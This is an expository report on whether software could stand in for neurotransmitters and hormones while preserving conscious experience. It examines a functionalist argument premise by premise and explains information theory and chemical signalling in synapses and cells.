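# Brain Chemistry, Computation and Experience: Whether Neurotransmitters and Hormones Could Be Replaced by Software

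## The question, and the argument that experience cannot depend on chemicals as such

When something frightens a person, the adrenal glands release adrenaline into the blood. The heart beats faster and harder, the airways widen, and the person feels afraid. Very little adrenaline gets into the brain, but nerves carry signals about the pounding heart there. Cells in the brainstem also release a close chemical relative, noradrenaline, over much of the brain. Learning can attach such a reaction to almost anything. In *Are we Explaining Consciousness Yet?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2000) gives the example of a woman who was once hit by a yellow car. One shade of yellow has set off "neuromodulator alarm floods" in her ever since.

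Could software replace neurotransmitters and hormones and leave experience intact? It is natural to think that the chemicals are part of fear and don't just transmit it. Alcohol and antidepressants change how people feel by acting on the brain's chemical signalling. A computer has no glands and no adrenaline, so on this view it might act frightened but could not feel frightened. The opposing view is that adrenaline matters for what it does, which is to spread an alarm, and an alarm can also be spread by bell or by radio. If the brain's chemistry is one more way of processing information, then perhaps something else, including software, could do the same work and the fear would still be there.

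### Signals in the brain and the blood

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. The fast signal within it is mostly electrical. The cell fires a spike, a pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second, which runs along its output fibre to synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. Signalling between neurons is mostly chemical. At most synapses, the spike makes the neuron release a neurotransmitter, a molecule that crosses a tiny gap and affects the next cell, for instance by making it more or less likely to fire. Glutamate and GABA are the most common neurotransmitters in the human brain. Some synapses pass electric current directly between cells instead.

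A neuromodulator, such as dopamine or serotonin, is a signalling molecule that changes how neurons respond to other signals, often over a wide area and for seconds or longer. A hormone is a signalling molecule that the blood carries to distant cells. Both act through receptors, which are proteins that bind a signalling molecule and change what the cell does. A cell with no receptor for a hormone generally doesn't respond to it, however much of it is in the blood. The two terms describe functions, and one molecule can have more than one. Noradrenaline is a neuromodulator when brainstem neurons release it and a hormone when the adrenal glands do.

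### Experience, and two views of what it depends on

Philosophers use "experience", or "phenomenal consciousness", to mean what it is like to be in a mental state. They call its felt qualities, such as the hurt of a pain or the look of red, qualia. Ned Block, a philosopher at New York University, said on the Mindscape podcast that no one can define experience and that one can only point to it. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, gives the examples of the sting you notice when you pinch the back of your hand and what it is like to be thirsty. He contrasts these with the visual processing that extracts an object's shape from the light on your retina, which doesn't feel like anything.

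Block distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning, decision and report. When a person is frightened, how the fear feels is phenomenal, while access consciousness lets the person report the danger and plan an escape. Block thinks one could occur without the other, so a machine might have access to information but no experience. The argument about chemicals concerns phenomenal consciousness.

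Some philosophers use "qualia" to mean properties of experience that are independent of everything that causes the experience and everything it causes. Dennett sees no reason to believe in qualia of that sort, and compares the belief to a naive American's hunch that dollars, unlike other currencies, have a value of their own beyond what they will buy. This report uses "qualia" to mean what an experience is like, without assuming that this is independent of the experience's causes and effects.

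One family of answers to the question of what experience depends on starts by distinguishing a role, which is a pattern of causes and effects, from its realizer, the physical mechanism that fills it. Block gives the example of a machine that adds, which could use electronic circuits, relays and switches, or gears and pulleys. Functionalists hold that different mechanisms could likewise realize the same mental state. Dennett draws a comparison with the heart, which is basically a pump and could be replaced by a device made of any material, as long as it pumped properly and did not damage the blood. Computational functionalism is the more specific view that the relevant roles are computational, and that carrying out the right computation is enough for experience, whatever carries it out.

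Biological naturalism is the view that experience depends on biological properties that running a program does not supply. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth describes it as the idea that only living systems, though perhaps not all of them, are conscious, and adds that life need not be carbon-based. Saad's *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* defines a more specific thesis, the "biological requirement", that having experiences requires having biological states. Neither formulation singles out dopamine or adrenaline, so a biological naturalist can think that life matters to experience without having a view on which molecules do.

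### The argument

The argument that experience cannot depend on chemicals as such is old in cognitive science, and people often make it in passing. A philosopher interviewed for the HRI Podcast's *Emotions And Consciousness In Robots* (2022) explained feelings by the information processing that neurons do, "or perhaps also in virtue of hormones", as if it made little difference which. Dennett makes the argument more carefully. Neuroscientists have found that chemical messengers matter a great deal to how the mind works, and Dennett thinks they matter "because—and only because" they have functional roles that make important differences. The full argument has five premises and two conclusions.

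(P1) The brain is an information-processing organ.

(P2) Neurotransmitters and hormones are among its means of processing information.

(P3) Experience depends only on what processing goes on, not on the means.

(P4) Something could do the same processing without those chemicals.

(C1) So experience is not tied to those chemicals.

(P5) Software on a digital computer can do the same processing, and would be doing it, not merely describing it.

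(C2) So such software would have experience.

"Information processing" here means taking in, transforming and using signals that carry information, by any physical means. Digital computation is a narrower kind of processing, in which strings of discrete, reliably distinguishable states are processed according to rules. So a person can accept P1 and still think that the brain is not a digital computer and works on quite different principles from a laptop.

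The second half of P5 is there because a computer can represent a process (a simulation) without producing an actual instance of it (a realization). A program that models a storm produces no rain, but a program that adds two numbers really does add them. Anyone who asserts P5 assumes that the brain's processing is like addition, in that a program can realize it and not only simulate it.

### What follows from what

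C1 depends on both P3 and P4. In the earlier example, some processing is going on in the frightened person's brain, and she feels afraid. Given P4, another system could do the same processing without any noradrenaline. Given P3, experience depends only on the processing, so that system would feel afraid too. Fear without noradrenaline is therefore possible. Without P3, the other system might match her processing exactly and feel nothing. Without P4, perhaps only noradrenaline and molecules like it can do that processing, in which case experience would depend on the chemicals by way of the processing.

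C1 is a conclusion about what is possible, and is compatible with chemicals mattering enormously in human beings. A drug that blocks a receptor changes the processing in a brain, so a functionalist expects it to change what the person feels too. Evidence that drugs alter moods is therefore not enough to decide between the two camps.

The argument for C2 relies on P3 and P5. It has the same form as the argument for C1, with a digital computer in place of the unspecified other system. But P5 is a much stronger premise than P4. Because a computer contains no neurotransmitters, P5 implies P4, but P4 could be true even if P5 is false. If engineers could build working neurons around different molecules, or in an analog device whose voltages vary continuously as the chemical concentrations do, that would be enough to establish C1, given P3, but it would not show that a program could replace the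 chemicals.

P1 and P2 establish that chemistry is among the things a replacement would have to reproduce, but they do not imply P3. Thagard (2002), in *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation*, complains that almost all computational models of the mind leave out neurotransmitters, hormones and other molecules, and argues that this chemical complexity matters to what the brain computes. This argument supports P2. A modeller who accepts it will want to add the molecules' effects to the model, but has learned nothing about whether the finished model would feel anything.

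A mechanical adding machine shows the gap in the argument. The counterparts of P1 and P2 are true of it, since it processes information and its gears are among the means by which it does so. Some facts about the machine, such as the sums it produces, depend only on the processing and would be the same for an electronic calculator, while others, such as its clatter, depend on the gears. P3 amounts to the claim that experience is like the sums rather than the clatter, which does not follow from P1 and P2. The slogan that chemistry is "only" another way of processing information tends to obscure this. P2 is compatible with the chemicals doing other things as well, and even if they do nothing else, experience might still depend on how the processing is done.

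The phrase "the same processing", which appears in both P4 and P5, is also ambiguous about how much detail it covers. If it means an outline of the steps involved (detect the threat, drop other activity, ready the body, store the memory), machines could plausibly do it. The argument then depends on P3, and it is far from obvious that experience depends on nothing beyond such an outline. If it means the effect of every molecule on every receptor, P3 is easier to accept, because little is left over to count as "the means", but P4 and P5 become very demanding. *Does consciousness require biology? (2025)*, a blogger's functionalist response to a paper by Block, makes the related point that whatever realizes a role also fills some lower-level role, so the dispute may be about "where the crucial layer of functionality resides". The argument only works if the level of detail stays the same from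 P3 through to the conclusion, so it fails if P3 is defended at the level of molecules and P5 at the level of the outline.

### Who rejects what

A computational functionalist who thinks ordinary computers could support experience accepts all five premises and both conclusions. Dennett describes this position as general functionalism combined with a set of empirical bets, including one that chemistry doesn't matter. Many of these bets have gone badly. Researchers who hoped to ignore neuromodulators or the precise timing of spikes found that they could not explain how the mind works without them. Dennett does not count this against functionalism, because each of these details turned out to matter for what it does. The findings therefore support P2 and do not affect P3.

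Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, sorts biological naturalists into two "flavors". Some think that computers of familiar kinds will never manage some function or sophisticated behaviour that consciousness requires, so they object to P5 and sometimes to P4 as well. Others think that a computer could match a conscious animal in its behaviour and in the broad organization of its mind and still have no experience, because the low-level processes would be wrong. They deny P3 if "the same processing" means the same broad organization.

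Block is the clearest doubter of P3, though a tentative one. On Mindscape he suggested that consciousness may need a certain kind of implementation of the brain's computations, and speculated that the interaction between electrical and chemical signals might be what matters. He called this view "equally plausible" but said he had no strong evidence for it. He also denied that he was defending a particular material, and thought neurons that used different ions might do just as well if the mechanisms were similar. So Block could accept C1, at least for some substitute chemicals, while rejecting P3, the premise meant to support it. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio goes further. In passages quoted in *Feeling and Knowing. Making Minds Conscious*, he calls the belief that minds do not depend on what supports them a "bizarre consequence" of the success of computing.

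Mazviita Chirimuuta's *Evidencing Biological Naturalism* (2026) argues against P4, on the grounds that role and realizer are too closely connected in living, conscious beings for the role to be transferred to another material. If so, Block is mistaken to ask which of the two determines experience. Schwitzgebel reports a similar worry from the philosopher Rosa Cao, who points to how many biological details affect what a neuron does. Schwitzgebel concludes that a perfect substitute for a neuron would probably have to be another biological neuron. He sees this as a problem for one well-known argument that silicon could be conscious, but does not treat it as proof that silicon never could be.

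One can reject P5 alone. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that a computational functionalist can hold that consciousness requires analog computation, and so deny that digital machines can be conscious. Godfrey-Smith (2023), who is unsympathetic to computational functionalism, also sees hardware as the obstacle. He says an artificial system would need a different kind of hardware to be as good a candidate for consciousness as a fly.

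Seth doubts nearly every step, beginning with P1. He finds "information processing" unhelpfully vague, partly because the mathematics of information applies to almost anything, and he considers it an open question whether brains compute at all. He lists freely diffusing neurotransmitters among the things in the brain that may not be computational in the sense that a digital computer is. Few people object to P2 itself, and those who resist it mostly do so because they already doubt P1.

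Rejecting a premise of an argument does not refute its conclusion. Campero and colleagues note that someone could give up computational functionalism, and P3 with it, and still hold that some digital machines are conscious because their hardware happens to meet a further, non-computational condition.

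## What it means to say that the brain processes information

P1, the premise that the brain is an information-processing organ, is ambiguous, even though it sounds like textbook biology. "Information" has several meanings, and under some of them nearly everything in the universe carries it. Seth's complaint that the phrase is too vague is fair until someone chooses a meaning, and how much P1 adds to the argument depends on that choice.

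### Measuring information

The best-known meaning of "information" comes from the mathematician and engineer Claude Shannon, who in 1948 was studying how to send messages efficiently over noisy lines. His measure depends on which messages the sender could have sent and how likely each one was, regardless of what they are about. Unlikely messages carry more information because they are more surprising. The unit is the bit, which is the amount you learn from seeing how a fair coin landed. *Computation vs. information processing* (Piccinini and Scarantino, 2010) gives the example of an experiment with two possible outcomes, one with a probability of 0.9999 and the other with a probability of 0.0001. The likely outcome provides about 0.0001 bits of information and the unlikely one about 13.

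To find out how well a signal gets through, researchers use mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For a signal S and a response R, the formula is:

I(R;S) = Σ P(r,s) × log₂ [ P(r,s) / (P(r) × P(s)) ]

Here P(r,s) is the probability that signal s and response r occur together, P(r) and P(s) are their separate probabilities, and the sum runs over every combination of r and s. If the response is independent of the signal, P(r,s) equals P(r) × P(s), so every logarithm is zero and so is the mutual information.

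Suppose a hormone's level is high half the time and low half the time, and a cell responds by switching a gene on or off. If the gene is on exactly when the hormone is high, only two combinations occur, each with a probability of 0.5. Each contributes 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.5 bits, so the total is 1 bit. Now suppose the response is wrong one time in ten, whichever level the hormone is at. The two correct combinations each have a probability of 0.45 and contribute about 0.38 bits. The two incorrect ones each have a probability of 0.05 and contribute about −0.12 bits. The total is about 0.53 bits, so an error rate of 10% removes almost half the information. At an error rate of 50%, the gene's state would carry no information about the hormone's level.

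### Information about something

Shannon's measure of information does not depend on meaning. As Piccinini and Scarantino point out, the nonsense string "2#r %h@" can carry more Shannon information than the word "avocado" if it is less likely to occur. But people who describe the brain as processing information usually mean information about something, such as a face or a drop in blood sugar.

Smoke carries information about fire because of a reliable physical connection between the two. Piccinini and Scarantino call this natural information. It cannot be false, since smoke that came from something other than a fire would not carry the information that there was a fire. Words and other conventional signs carry what they call non-natural information, which can be false. If three rings of a bell mean that a bus is full, they still mean that when somebody rings them on an empty bus.

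One of their examples is the sentence "I have a toothache". It carries natural information about a toothache only if people reliably have one when they say it. Its non-natural information is its meaning in English, which it has even when the speaker is lying.

Piccinini and Scarantino think that neuroscientists who talk about information processing generally mean natural information. That sense also suits P1 best. Spikes in the optic nerve carry natural information about light because they vary reliably with it. Chemicals can carry natural information in the same way if their levels vary reliably with something, since the signal doesn't have to be electrical.

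### Information processing and computation

Many people use "information processing" and "computation" interchangeably. Piccinini and Scarantino trace this usage to the cybernetics movement of the 1940s, which blended Claude Shannon's theory of communication with Alan Turing's theory of computation. They argue that neither information processing nor computation implies the other, at least when "computation" means digital computation. A computer can put nonsense strings in alphabetical order, though the strings carry no information about anything outside the computer. And a device can process information in continuously varying signals without digital computation.

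They also define a much broader notion, generic computation, which covers digital computers, analog computers and whatever neurons do with spikes. A generic computation is a process whose function is to manipulate "medium-independent vehicles" according to a rule. A vehicle is the physical state or signal that the process operates on. It is medium-independent if the process depends only on differences between parts of the vehicle, not on what the vehicle is made of. For example, an engineer could implement the rule "if both inputs are high, make the output high; otherwise make it low" with voltages, water pressure or lever positions, because the rule requires only that high and low be different.

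Biologists explain digestion by dividing the digestive system into organized parts with functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes an influential account that explains computing systems in the same way. Digestion differs from computation, however, because describing what it does requires naming substances, such as the starch it turns into sugars and the proteins it turns into amino acids. A machine that went through the same sequence of steps using voltages would not produce these nutrients.

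Medium independence is a stricter condition than multiple realizability, which requires only that different materials could do the same job. Gualtiero Piccinini's blog post *Information Processing, Computation, and Medium Independence* gives the example of a mousetrap. Mousetraps are multiply realizable because people can build them in many ways, but they are not medium independent because they have to catch mice, which are a specific kind of thing. Similarly, digestion can take place in a flask of enzymes as well as in a gut, but only if the right molecules go in and come out.

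Whether all information processing is generic computation matters a good deal for the argument about chemicals. Piccinini and Scarantino thought in 2010 that it was, because the same information can come in many physical forms. Wajnerman Paz disagrees in *Modal Considerations on Information Processing and Computation in the Nervous System* (2013). A scent and a pattern of light can both carry information about the same prey because of their relation to it, though they have nothing physical in common. But the workings of a system that uses the scent might still depend on very specific properties of its molecules. In his blog post, Piccinini also allows for medium-dependent information processing, which would not count as computation.

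Wajnerman Paz seems to be right. If so, P1 could be true of a brain whose processing depended entirely on particular chemicals, and accepting P1 leaves open whether those chemicals are replaceable. *The case against medium independence* (2024) even gives a reason to expect evolution to produce such brains, because energy is a strict constraint on nervous systems and medium-independent processing never gets the most out of a given physical system. Whether actual neurotransmitters are medium-independent is a biological question that the definitions cannot settle.

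### Is the claim trivial?

Piccinini and Scarantino call it "trivial" that cognition involves generic computation, because they define generic computation broadly enough to include any manipulation of medium-independent vehicles. The philosopher Corey Maley argues that this definition fails on either reading of medium independence, because one reading counts too many things as computing and the other may exclude neural processes.

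Natural information raises a similar worry because almost everything carries it. If carrying information were enough, P1 would be true of rocks. A tree's rings carry information about its age, and a rock's temperature on a sunny morning carries information about how long the sun has been up. In an even looser sense, borrowed from thermodynamics, any difference between two distinguishable states of a system carries information.

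To process information in the broad sense used in P1, a system has to take in signals, transform them and use them. A rock's temperature varies with the sun, but the rock makes no use of that. A thermostat qualifies because it uses the temperature of a room to switch the heating on and off. The definition therefore excludes some things, but it is not very demanding. It also includes a great many living cells that have nothing to do with the brain.

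*Information Transduction Capacity of Noisy Biochemical Signaling Networks* (Cheong, Rhee and colleagues, 2011) measured how much information a chemical pathway transmits in mouse fibroblasts (connective tissue cells). The signal was TNF, a protein involved in inflammation. When TNF binds to a fibroblast's receptors, another protein, NF-κB, moves into the cell's nucleus and helps switch on genes. The researchers exposed thousands of cells to various concentrations of TNF and measured the NF-κB in each nucleus 30 minutes later, when the response peaks. Genetically identical cells responded differently to the same concentration, and the responses to different concentrations overlapped.

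From these overlaps the researchers calculated the most information that the response could carry about the concentration, whichever concentrations a cell tended to encounter. It was 0.92 bits. Since 2 to the power of 0.92 is about 1.9, this is roughly enough to distinguish two concentrations, or in practice to register whether TNF is there or not. Several other pathways also had a limit of about 1 bit, and the best that the team examined, in fruit fly embryos, reached 1.61. (These figures don't mean that the cells never make mistakes. As *Limits on information transduction through amplitude and frequency regulation of transcription factor* points out, a pathway can carry 1 bit and still sometimes confuse two signals.)

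Adding a second pathway inside the same cell hardly helped. NF-κB and another protein that responds to TNF together carried 1.05 bits, because much of the noise enters at the receptors, before the two pathways divide. Pooling cells worked better, with the average response of 14 cells carrying up to 1.8 bits.

These experiments measured only the transmission of information, and a telephone wire can do that. *Information processing in the NF-κB pathway* distinguishes transmission from processing, in which a network with feedback and delays combines incoming signals and converts them into a response, such as cell survival or self-destruction. Cells throughout the body do this, some of them with the same molecules that neurons use. *Application of information theory in systems biology* lists a study of single cells in which the signal was the neurotransmitter acetylcholine. Kirkpatrick (2022),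 in *Biological computation*, estimates that the heart has about the computing power of a slug, much of it outside the heart's forty thousand neurons, and that a Venus flytrap has about that of a lobster ganglion (a small cluster of neurons). These comparisons depend heavily on what counts as computation, but it is hard to deny that information processing in the broad sense happens well outside the brain.

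### What sets the brain apart

The brain differs from a fibroblast partly in its function. Fibroblasts process signals to build and maintain connective tissue, and the heart processes them to pump blood. The brain's main function is to control the animal, using signals about the body and the surroundings to regulate the body and guide behaviour. Wajnerman Paz identifies the distinctive function of the nervous system as feedback control, in which a system uses the results of its own activity to adjust what it does next. In his view, this requires information processing but not computation.

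The number of cells also matters. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, and many of them receive signals from thousands of others. If 14 fibroblasts can make finer distinctions than one, it is not surprising that networks of this size can tell apart thousands of faces.

The brain's control is also unusually flexible. With enough experience, a brain can connect almost any pattern it can detect to almost any action the body can perform. A fibroblast's response to TNF depends largely on which receptors and other proteins it has, and the cell will not start responding to a colour, as the woman's brain did in Dennett's example of the yellow car. Most of these differences are matters of degree, so they don't mark a sharp boundary between brains and everything else. But they explain why P1 is worth saying about a brain and would be an odd thing to say about a kidney, even though kidney cells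 also respond to hormones.

### Is it in the eye of the observer?

The philosopher John Searle denied that brains compute in the way that leaves photosynthesize, as a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Textbooks define computation as the manipulation of symbols, but being a symbol is not a physical property like mass. Voltages in a laptop are 0s and 1s only because people treat them that way, and people can treat anything that way. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle says that the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the structure of the program.

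Such matches are easy to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a rock that warms one degree at a time in the morning sun. If we label its successive temperatures 0, 1, 0 and 1, the rock has "computed" the sequence 0101. One common reply is that a real computation must follow a rule that would still hold under different conditions. A logic gate would have given a different output if its input had been different. The rock has no such rule, and whether it warms or cools next depends on the time of day. Searle thought a tighter definition could probably exclude his wall. But he thought the deeper problem would remain, because even the right pattern of physical events is a computation only if someone interprets it as one.

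The mechanistic account of computation tries to explain what makes something a computer by its function instead of by an observer's interpretation. In *Computing Mechanisms*, Piccinini defines a computing mechanism as one whose function is to produce output strings from input strings according to a general rule. This definition has the advantage of making sense of errors. A faulty calculator can get a sum wrong because there is something it is supposed to do, but a wall can't run WordStar incorrectly because it has no such function. Searle agreed that hearts pump blood whatever anyone thinks of them. If pumping is also the heart's function, because of what it does for the animal, then a neural circuit could have the function of using signals in a certain way for the same sort of reason, with no observer needed. This reply is only as strong as its account of functions. If functions were themselves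 a matter of how people chose to look at things, as the Stanford Encyclopedia warns, computation would again depend on an observer.

Searle also argued against the claim that the brain processes information. Suppose that a car is coming toward you. A computer model of vision takes in data about the light and prints the sentence "A car is coming." In you, the light sets off a series of electrochemical reactions that ends in a visual experience. Searle thought that calling these reactions information processing confuses a model with the thing it models, like mistaking a model of digestion for digestion.

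This is a good objection to the idea that the brain's work consists of turning symbols into other symbols, but P1 in the broad sense doesn't include that idea. The light carries natural information about the car whether or not anyone interprets it, and you use that information when you jump out of the way. Searle's example does show that an account of the processing might leave out the experience, which is a reason to doubt P3, the premise that experience depends only on the processing.

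### The dispute over neural codes

Neuroscientists often say that neurons "encode" features of the world in their spikes and that other parts of the brain "decode" them. Romain Brette (2018) argues in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* that this metaphor is a bad foundation for theories of the brain. He calls it "disconnected from the causal structure of the brain" (quoted in *Commentary on Brette*).

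Part of Brette's worry is about whose information it is. An experimenter who shows an animal a series of pictures and records its spikes can learn to infer the picture from the spikes, because she has access to both. The animal doesn't have access to both. To it, the spikes are just its own brain activity, and nothing inside it stands apart from that activity to read it. *Neural coding* (Brette, 2019) discusses the spiking cells of the heart, whose firing rate varies with running speed. Even some defenders of neural coding object to saying that these cells encode running speed, but it isn't clear what they think is missing.

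He also thinks that talk of codes wrongly suggests that the brain is organized like a bureaucracy, with officials passing forms along a chain of command. In his view, the brain is active on its own, and it and the environment continually affect each other.

Barack and Jaegle (2019) reply that Brette has misunderstood the causal claims researchers make when they divide a system into parts and analyse what each one does. They consider such analyses coherent and essential for building models of the brain. Another critic, the psychologist Randy Gallistel, argues that an animal navigating by the sun must subtract one angle from another to find its way, so its brain must encode the angles. Brette answers that Gallistel takes a method that would solve the problem and assumes the animal must use it. He concedes that communication may be a reasonable model for the senses. The optic nerve is a bottleneck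 between the eye and the rest of the brain, so it makes sense to ask how much information gets through.

P1 is compatible with most of this, because it doesn't require anything in the brain to read a code. A signal can carry natural information, affect what a cell does, and so help to control the body without being translated back into a description of the world. Brette himself still uses the word "information" to mean knowledge that an organism builds up. His criticism has more force against inferring that an organism uses the information in a signal from the fact that researchers can measure it. The 0.92 bits in the fibroblasts are how much an observer could learn about the TNF by looking at the NF-κB. Showing how much of that makes a difference to the cell takes further evidence about which genes switch on and what the cell then does.

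### What else the brain does

The brain does more than process information. During childbirth, neurons that run from the hypothalamus, near the base of the brain, to the pituitary gland release the hormone oxytocin into the blood. The oxytocin binds to receptors on the muscle cells of the uterus and makes the muscle contract more strongly. This involves information processing, since the baby's head stretches the cervix, nerves signal this to the brain, and the brain releases more oxytocin. But the contraction itself is a physical push. The hormone also has to fit the receptors, so hospitals strengthen labour with a synthetic version of the same molecule. Software could calculate when to release oxytocin, but it would still need oxytocin to release, or another means of making the muscle contract.

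A defender of the argument can reply that the experience doesn't happen in the uterus, and that only the brain's processing matters to what the mother feels. That may well be true, but it is P3, not P1. In the broad sense P1 is true, and it isn't trivial, because controlling things with signals is such a large part of the brain's function. But P1 doesn't establish that the processing is computation, or that it would be the same in another medium. Processing information also can't be enough for experience unless fibroblasts have experiences too. Functionalists don't usually claim that they do, so they need to say which kinds of processing matter.

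## How neurotransmitters and hormones carry and transform signals

According to P2, neurotransmitters and hormones help the brain process information. To do that, they have to help transform messages as well as carry them between cells, for instance by combining them, amplifying them or changing how a cell responds to them. The fastest chemical signals cross a gap of about 20 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) and take effect in about a thousandth of a second. The slowest travel through the whole body in the blood, and their effects can last for days.

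### A fast synapse

Glutamate, the brain's main excitatory neurotransmitter, is an example of fast signalling. A neuron stores it in tiny membrane bubbles called vesicles, some of which are docked at the synapse. When a spike reaches the end of the neuron's output fibre, the change in voltage opens channels in the membrane and calcium ions flow in. The calcium concentration near the docked vesicles reaches roughly 10 to 100 micromolar, according to *The release of inhibition model reproduces kinetics and plasticity of neurotransmitter release*. That is at least a hundred times the resting level.

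The calcium binds to a sensor protein on the vesicle. The SNARE proteins, which join the vesicle to the cell's outer membrane, then change shape and pull the two membranes together until they fuse and the glutamate spills out. Most vesicles take about 100 microseconds to fuse, according to *A theory of synaptic transmission* (2021).

The gap is so narrow that the glutamate crosses it almost at once. *Going the Extra (Synaptic) Mile* puts the peak concentration in the gap at about 1.1 millimolar. By the same estimate, it then falls by almost two-thirds every 1.2 milliseconds, as the glutamate drifts away and nearby cells take it up. Meanwhile, some of the glutamate binds to receptors on the next neuron. Many of these receptors have a channel through the middle, which opens when glutamate binds and lets positive ions into the cell, making the cell more likely to fire. GABA acts on similar receptors,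 but their channels let in negative ions, which usually makes the cell less likely to fire. The whole sequence, from spike to response, takes about a millisecond.

An electrical synapse is much faster, because ions pass straight from one cell to the next in a few microseconds. Thagard, drawing on a cell biology textbook, gives two possible reasons why most synapses are chemical anyway. A chemical synapse can amplify a signal, so that one neuron can make several muscle cells contract. A neuron with many chemical synapses can also combine excitatory and inhibitory inputs before it fires. So even the simplest chemical signals in the brain help transform information as well as transmit it.

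### Slower signals through G proteins

Dopamine acts more slowly because its receptors don't contain channels. When dopamine binds to a D1 receptor, one of its two main types, the receptor changes shape and activates a G protein on the inside of the membrane. The G protein switches on an enzyme that makes cyclic AMP, a small molecule that spreads through the cell. Cyclic AMP activates another enzyme, protein kinase A, which attaches phosphate groups to other proteins. Some of these are ion channels, and the phosphate changes how easily they open. Biologists call cyclic AMP a second messenger because it carries the signal inside the cell while the dopamine stays outside.

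This chain of reactions takes from a fraction of a second to several seconds, and its effects can last much longer. It also amplifies the signal, because one enzyme molecule can activate hundreds of molecules at the next stage. D2, the other main type of dopamine receptor, works through a different G protein that reduces the production of cyclic AMP, so dopamine can have opposite effects on two neighbouring neurons.

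Dopamine can also act on cells that have no synapse with the neuron that released it. *Mechanisms of neuromodulatory volume transmission* (Özçete, Banerjee and Kaeser, 2024) reports that a vesicle holds between a few thousand and tens of thousands of dopamine molecules. The concentration at the vesicle's mouth must be hundreds of millimolar, but it probably drops to nanomolar levels, millions of times lower, within a few milliseconds and a few micrometres.

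Researchers disagree about how indiscriminate this kind of signalling is. Dopamine fibres have swellings along their length that contain the vesicles. Özçete and colleagues cite a finding that only about 1% of these swellings form anything like a synapse. But Bulumulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report more targeted release in *Synapse-like specializations at dopamine release sites orchestrate efficient and precise neuromodulatory signaling*. They grew mouse neurons on a film of sensors whose fluorescence changes when dopamine is present. Only about a third of the swellings released dopamine, and these tended to touch the cell body or branches of another neuron, particularly one with dopamine receptors.

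Neurons in a dish form contacts readily, so release may have looked more targeted in that experiment than it is in the brain. But the team also examined mouse brain tissue and found that clusters of dopamine receptors tended to lie close to the swellings. If dopamine acts mainly on the cell next to the point of release, neuromodulation depends more on specific connections between cells than biologists used to think.

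### Hormones that act on genes

Steroid hormones, such as oestradiol and cortisol, are slower still. Oestradiol comes mainly from the ovaries, and the blood carries it to every organ, including the brain. It dissolves in fat, so it can pass through cell membranes, and its main receptors are inside the cell. As Zhang, Bhattacharya and Andersen explain in *Ultrasensitive response motifs* (2013), receptors that have bound a steroid hormone join in pairs, which attach to particular stretches of DNA. The cell then makes more (or less) of the proteins that nearby genes encode.

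The pairing of hormone-bound receptors transforms the signal. When few receptors have bound the hormone, doubling that number can quadruple the number of pairs, because each bound receptor has twice as many potential partners.

The new proteins usually take between half an hour and many hours to build up, and they can last for days. In a neuron they may include receptors or enzymes that make neurotransmitters, so the hormone can change how the cell handles later signals. Steroids can also have faster effects that don't involve genes. Neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids such as oxytocin and the endorphins, mostly fall between dopamine and the steroids in speed. The scales below are approximate.

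| Kind of signal | Distance | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical synapse | Direct contact between cells | Microseconds |
| Fast chemical synapse | About 20 nanometres | About 1 millisecond |
| Dopamine acting through G proteins | Up to several micrometres | A fraction of a second to seconds, or longer |
| Neuropeptide | Micrometres, or much further in the blood | Under a second to days |
| Steroid hormone acting on genes | A metre or more, in the blood | Half an hour to days |

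### Dials and switches

All these chemical signals begin with a molecule binding to a receptor, so a good deal depends on how binding changes with concentration. Biologists often describe this with the Hill equation:

bound fraction = L^n / (K^n + L^n)

Here L is the concentration of the signalling molecule, and K is the concentration at which half of the binding sites are full. The Hill coefficient, n, sets how steep the curve is. It is 1 if the molecules bind independently, and greater than 1 if binding one molecule makes it easier for a receptor to bind the next.

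Setting the bound fraction to 10% gives (L/K)^n = 1/9, and setting it to 90% gives (L/K)^n = 9, so the concentration needed for 90% binding is 81^(1/n) times the concentration needed for 10%. If K is 10 nanomolar and n is 1, going from 10% to 90% binding takes an 81-fold rise in concentration, from about 1.1 to 90 nanomolar. With the same K and an n of 4, it takes only a 3-fold rise, from about 5.8 to 17.3 nanomolar. A receptor with an n of 1 therefore responds gradually over a wide range, like a dial, while one with an n of 4 works more like a switch, responding little below a certain concentration and almost fully not far above it.

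Real cells have both kinds of response. Zhang and colleagues report a coefficient of 1.4 to 1.6 for the activation of protein kinase A by cyclic AMP, so cyclic AMP must rise about 16- to 23-fold to take the enzyme from 10% to 90% of full activity. Neurotransmitter release has a much steeper response. At the synapse between nerve and muscle, release increases with roughly the fourth power of the calcium concentration outside the cell, so doubling the calcium can multiply it by 16. *Microphysiological Modeling of the Structure and Function of Neuromuscular Transmitter Release Sites* describes a computer model that reproduced this relationship without cooperation between the binding sites, because it had more sites than it needed to trigger release. Different mechanisms can therefore produce the same steep curve.

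K matters as well as n. In early measurements, K was about 25 nanomolar for D2 receptors and 1,000 nanomolar for D1 receptors. If n is 1, a dopamine concentration of 25 nanomolar fills half of the D2 receptors but only about 2% of the D1 receptors. At 1,000 nanomolar, it fills half of the D1 receptors and nearly all of the D2 receptors. Two neurons exposed to the same dopamine can therefore respond to different ranges of concentration if they have different receptors.

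A cell can link several steep steps to produce a much sharper switch than any one step would allow. If the product of a reaction promotes its own production, the reaction can keep going after the original signal has gone, which gives the cell a simple form of memory.

### A receptor that detects coincidences

Another type of glutamate receptor, the NMDA receptor, combines two signals. Glutamate has to bind before the receptor's channel can open, but when the neuron is at rest, a magnesium ion also plugs the channel. The magnesium comes out only when other inputs have made the inside of the cell less negative. Current therefore flows through the channel only if the sending neuron has released glutamate and the receiving neuron is already active. This resembles an AND gate, which gives an output only when both of its inputs are on. The match isn't exact, because the plug loosens gradually as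 the voltage changes. The two events also don't have to be simultaneous, since glutamate stays on the receptor for tens of milliseconds or longer.

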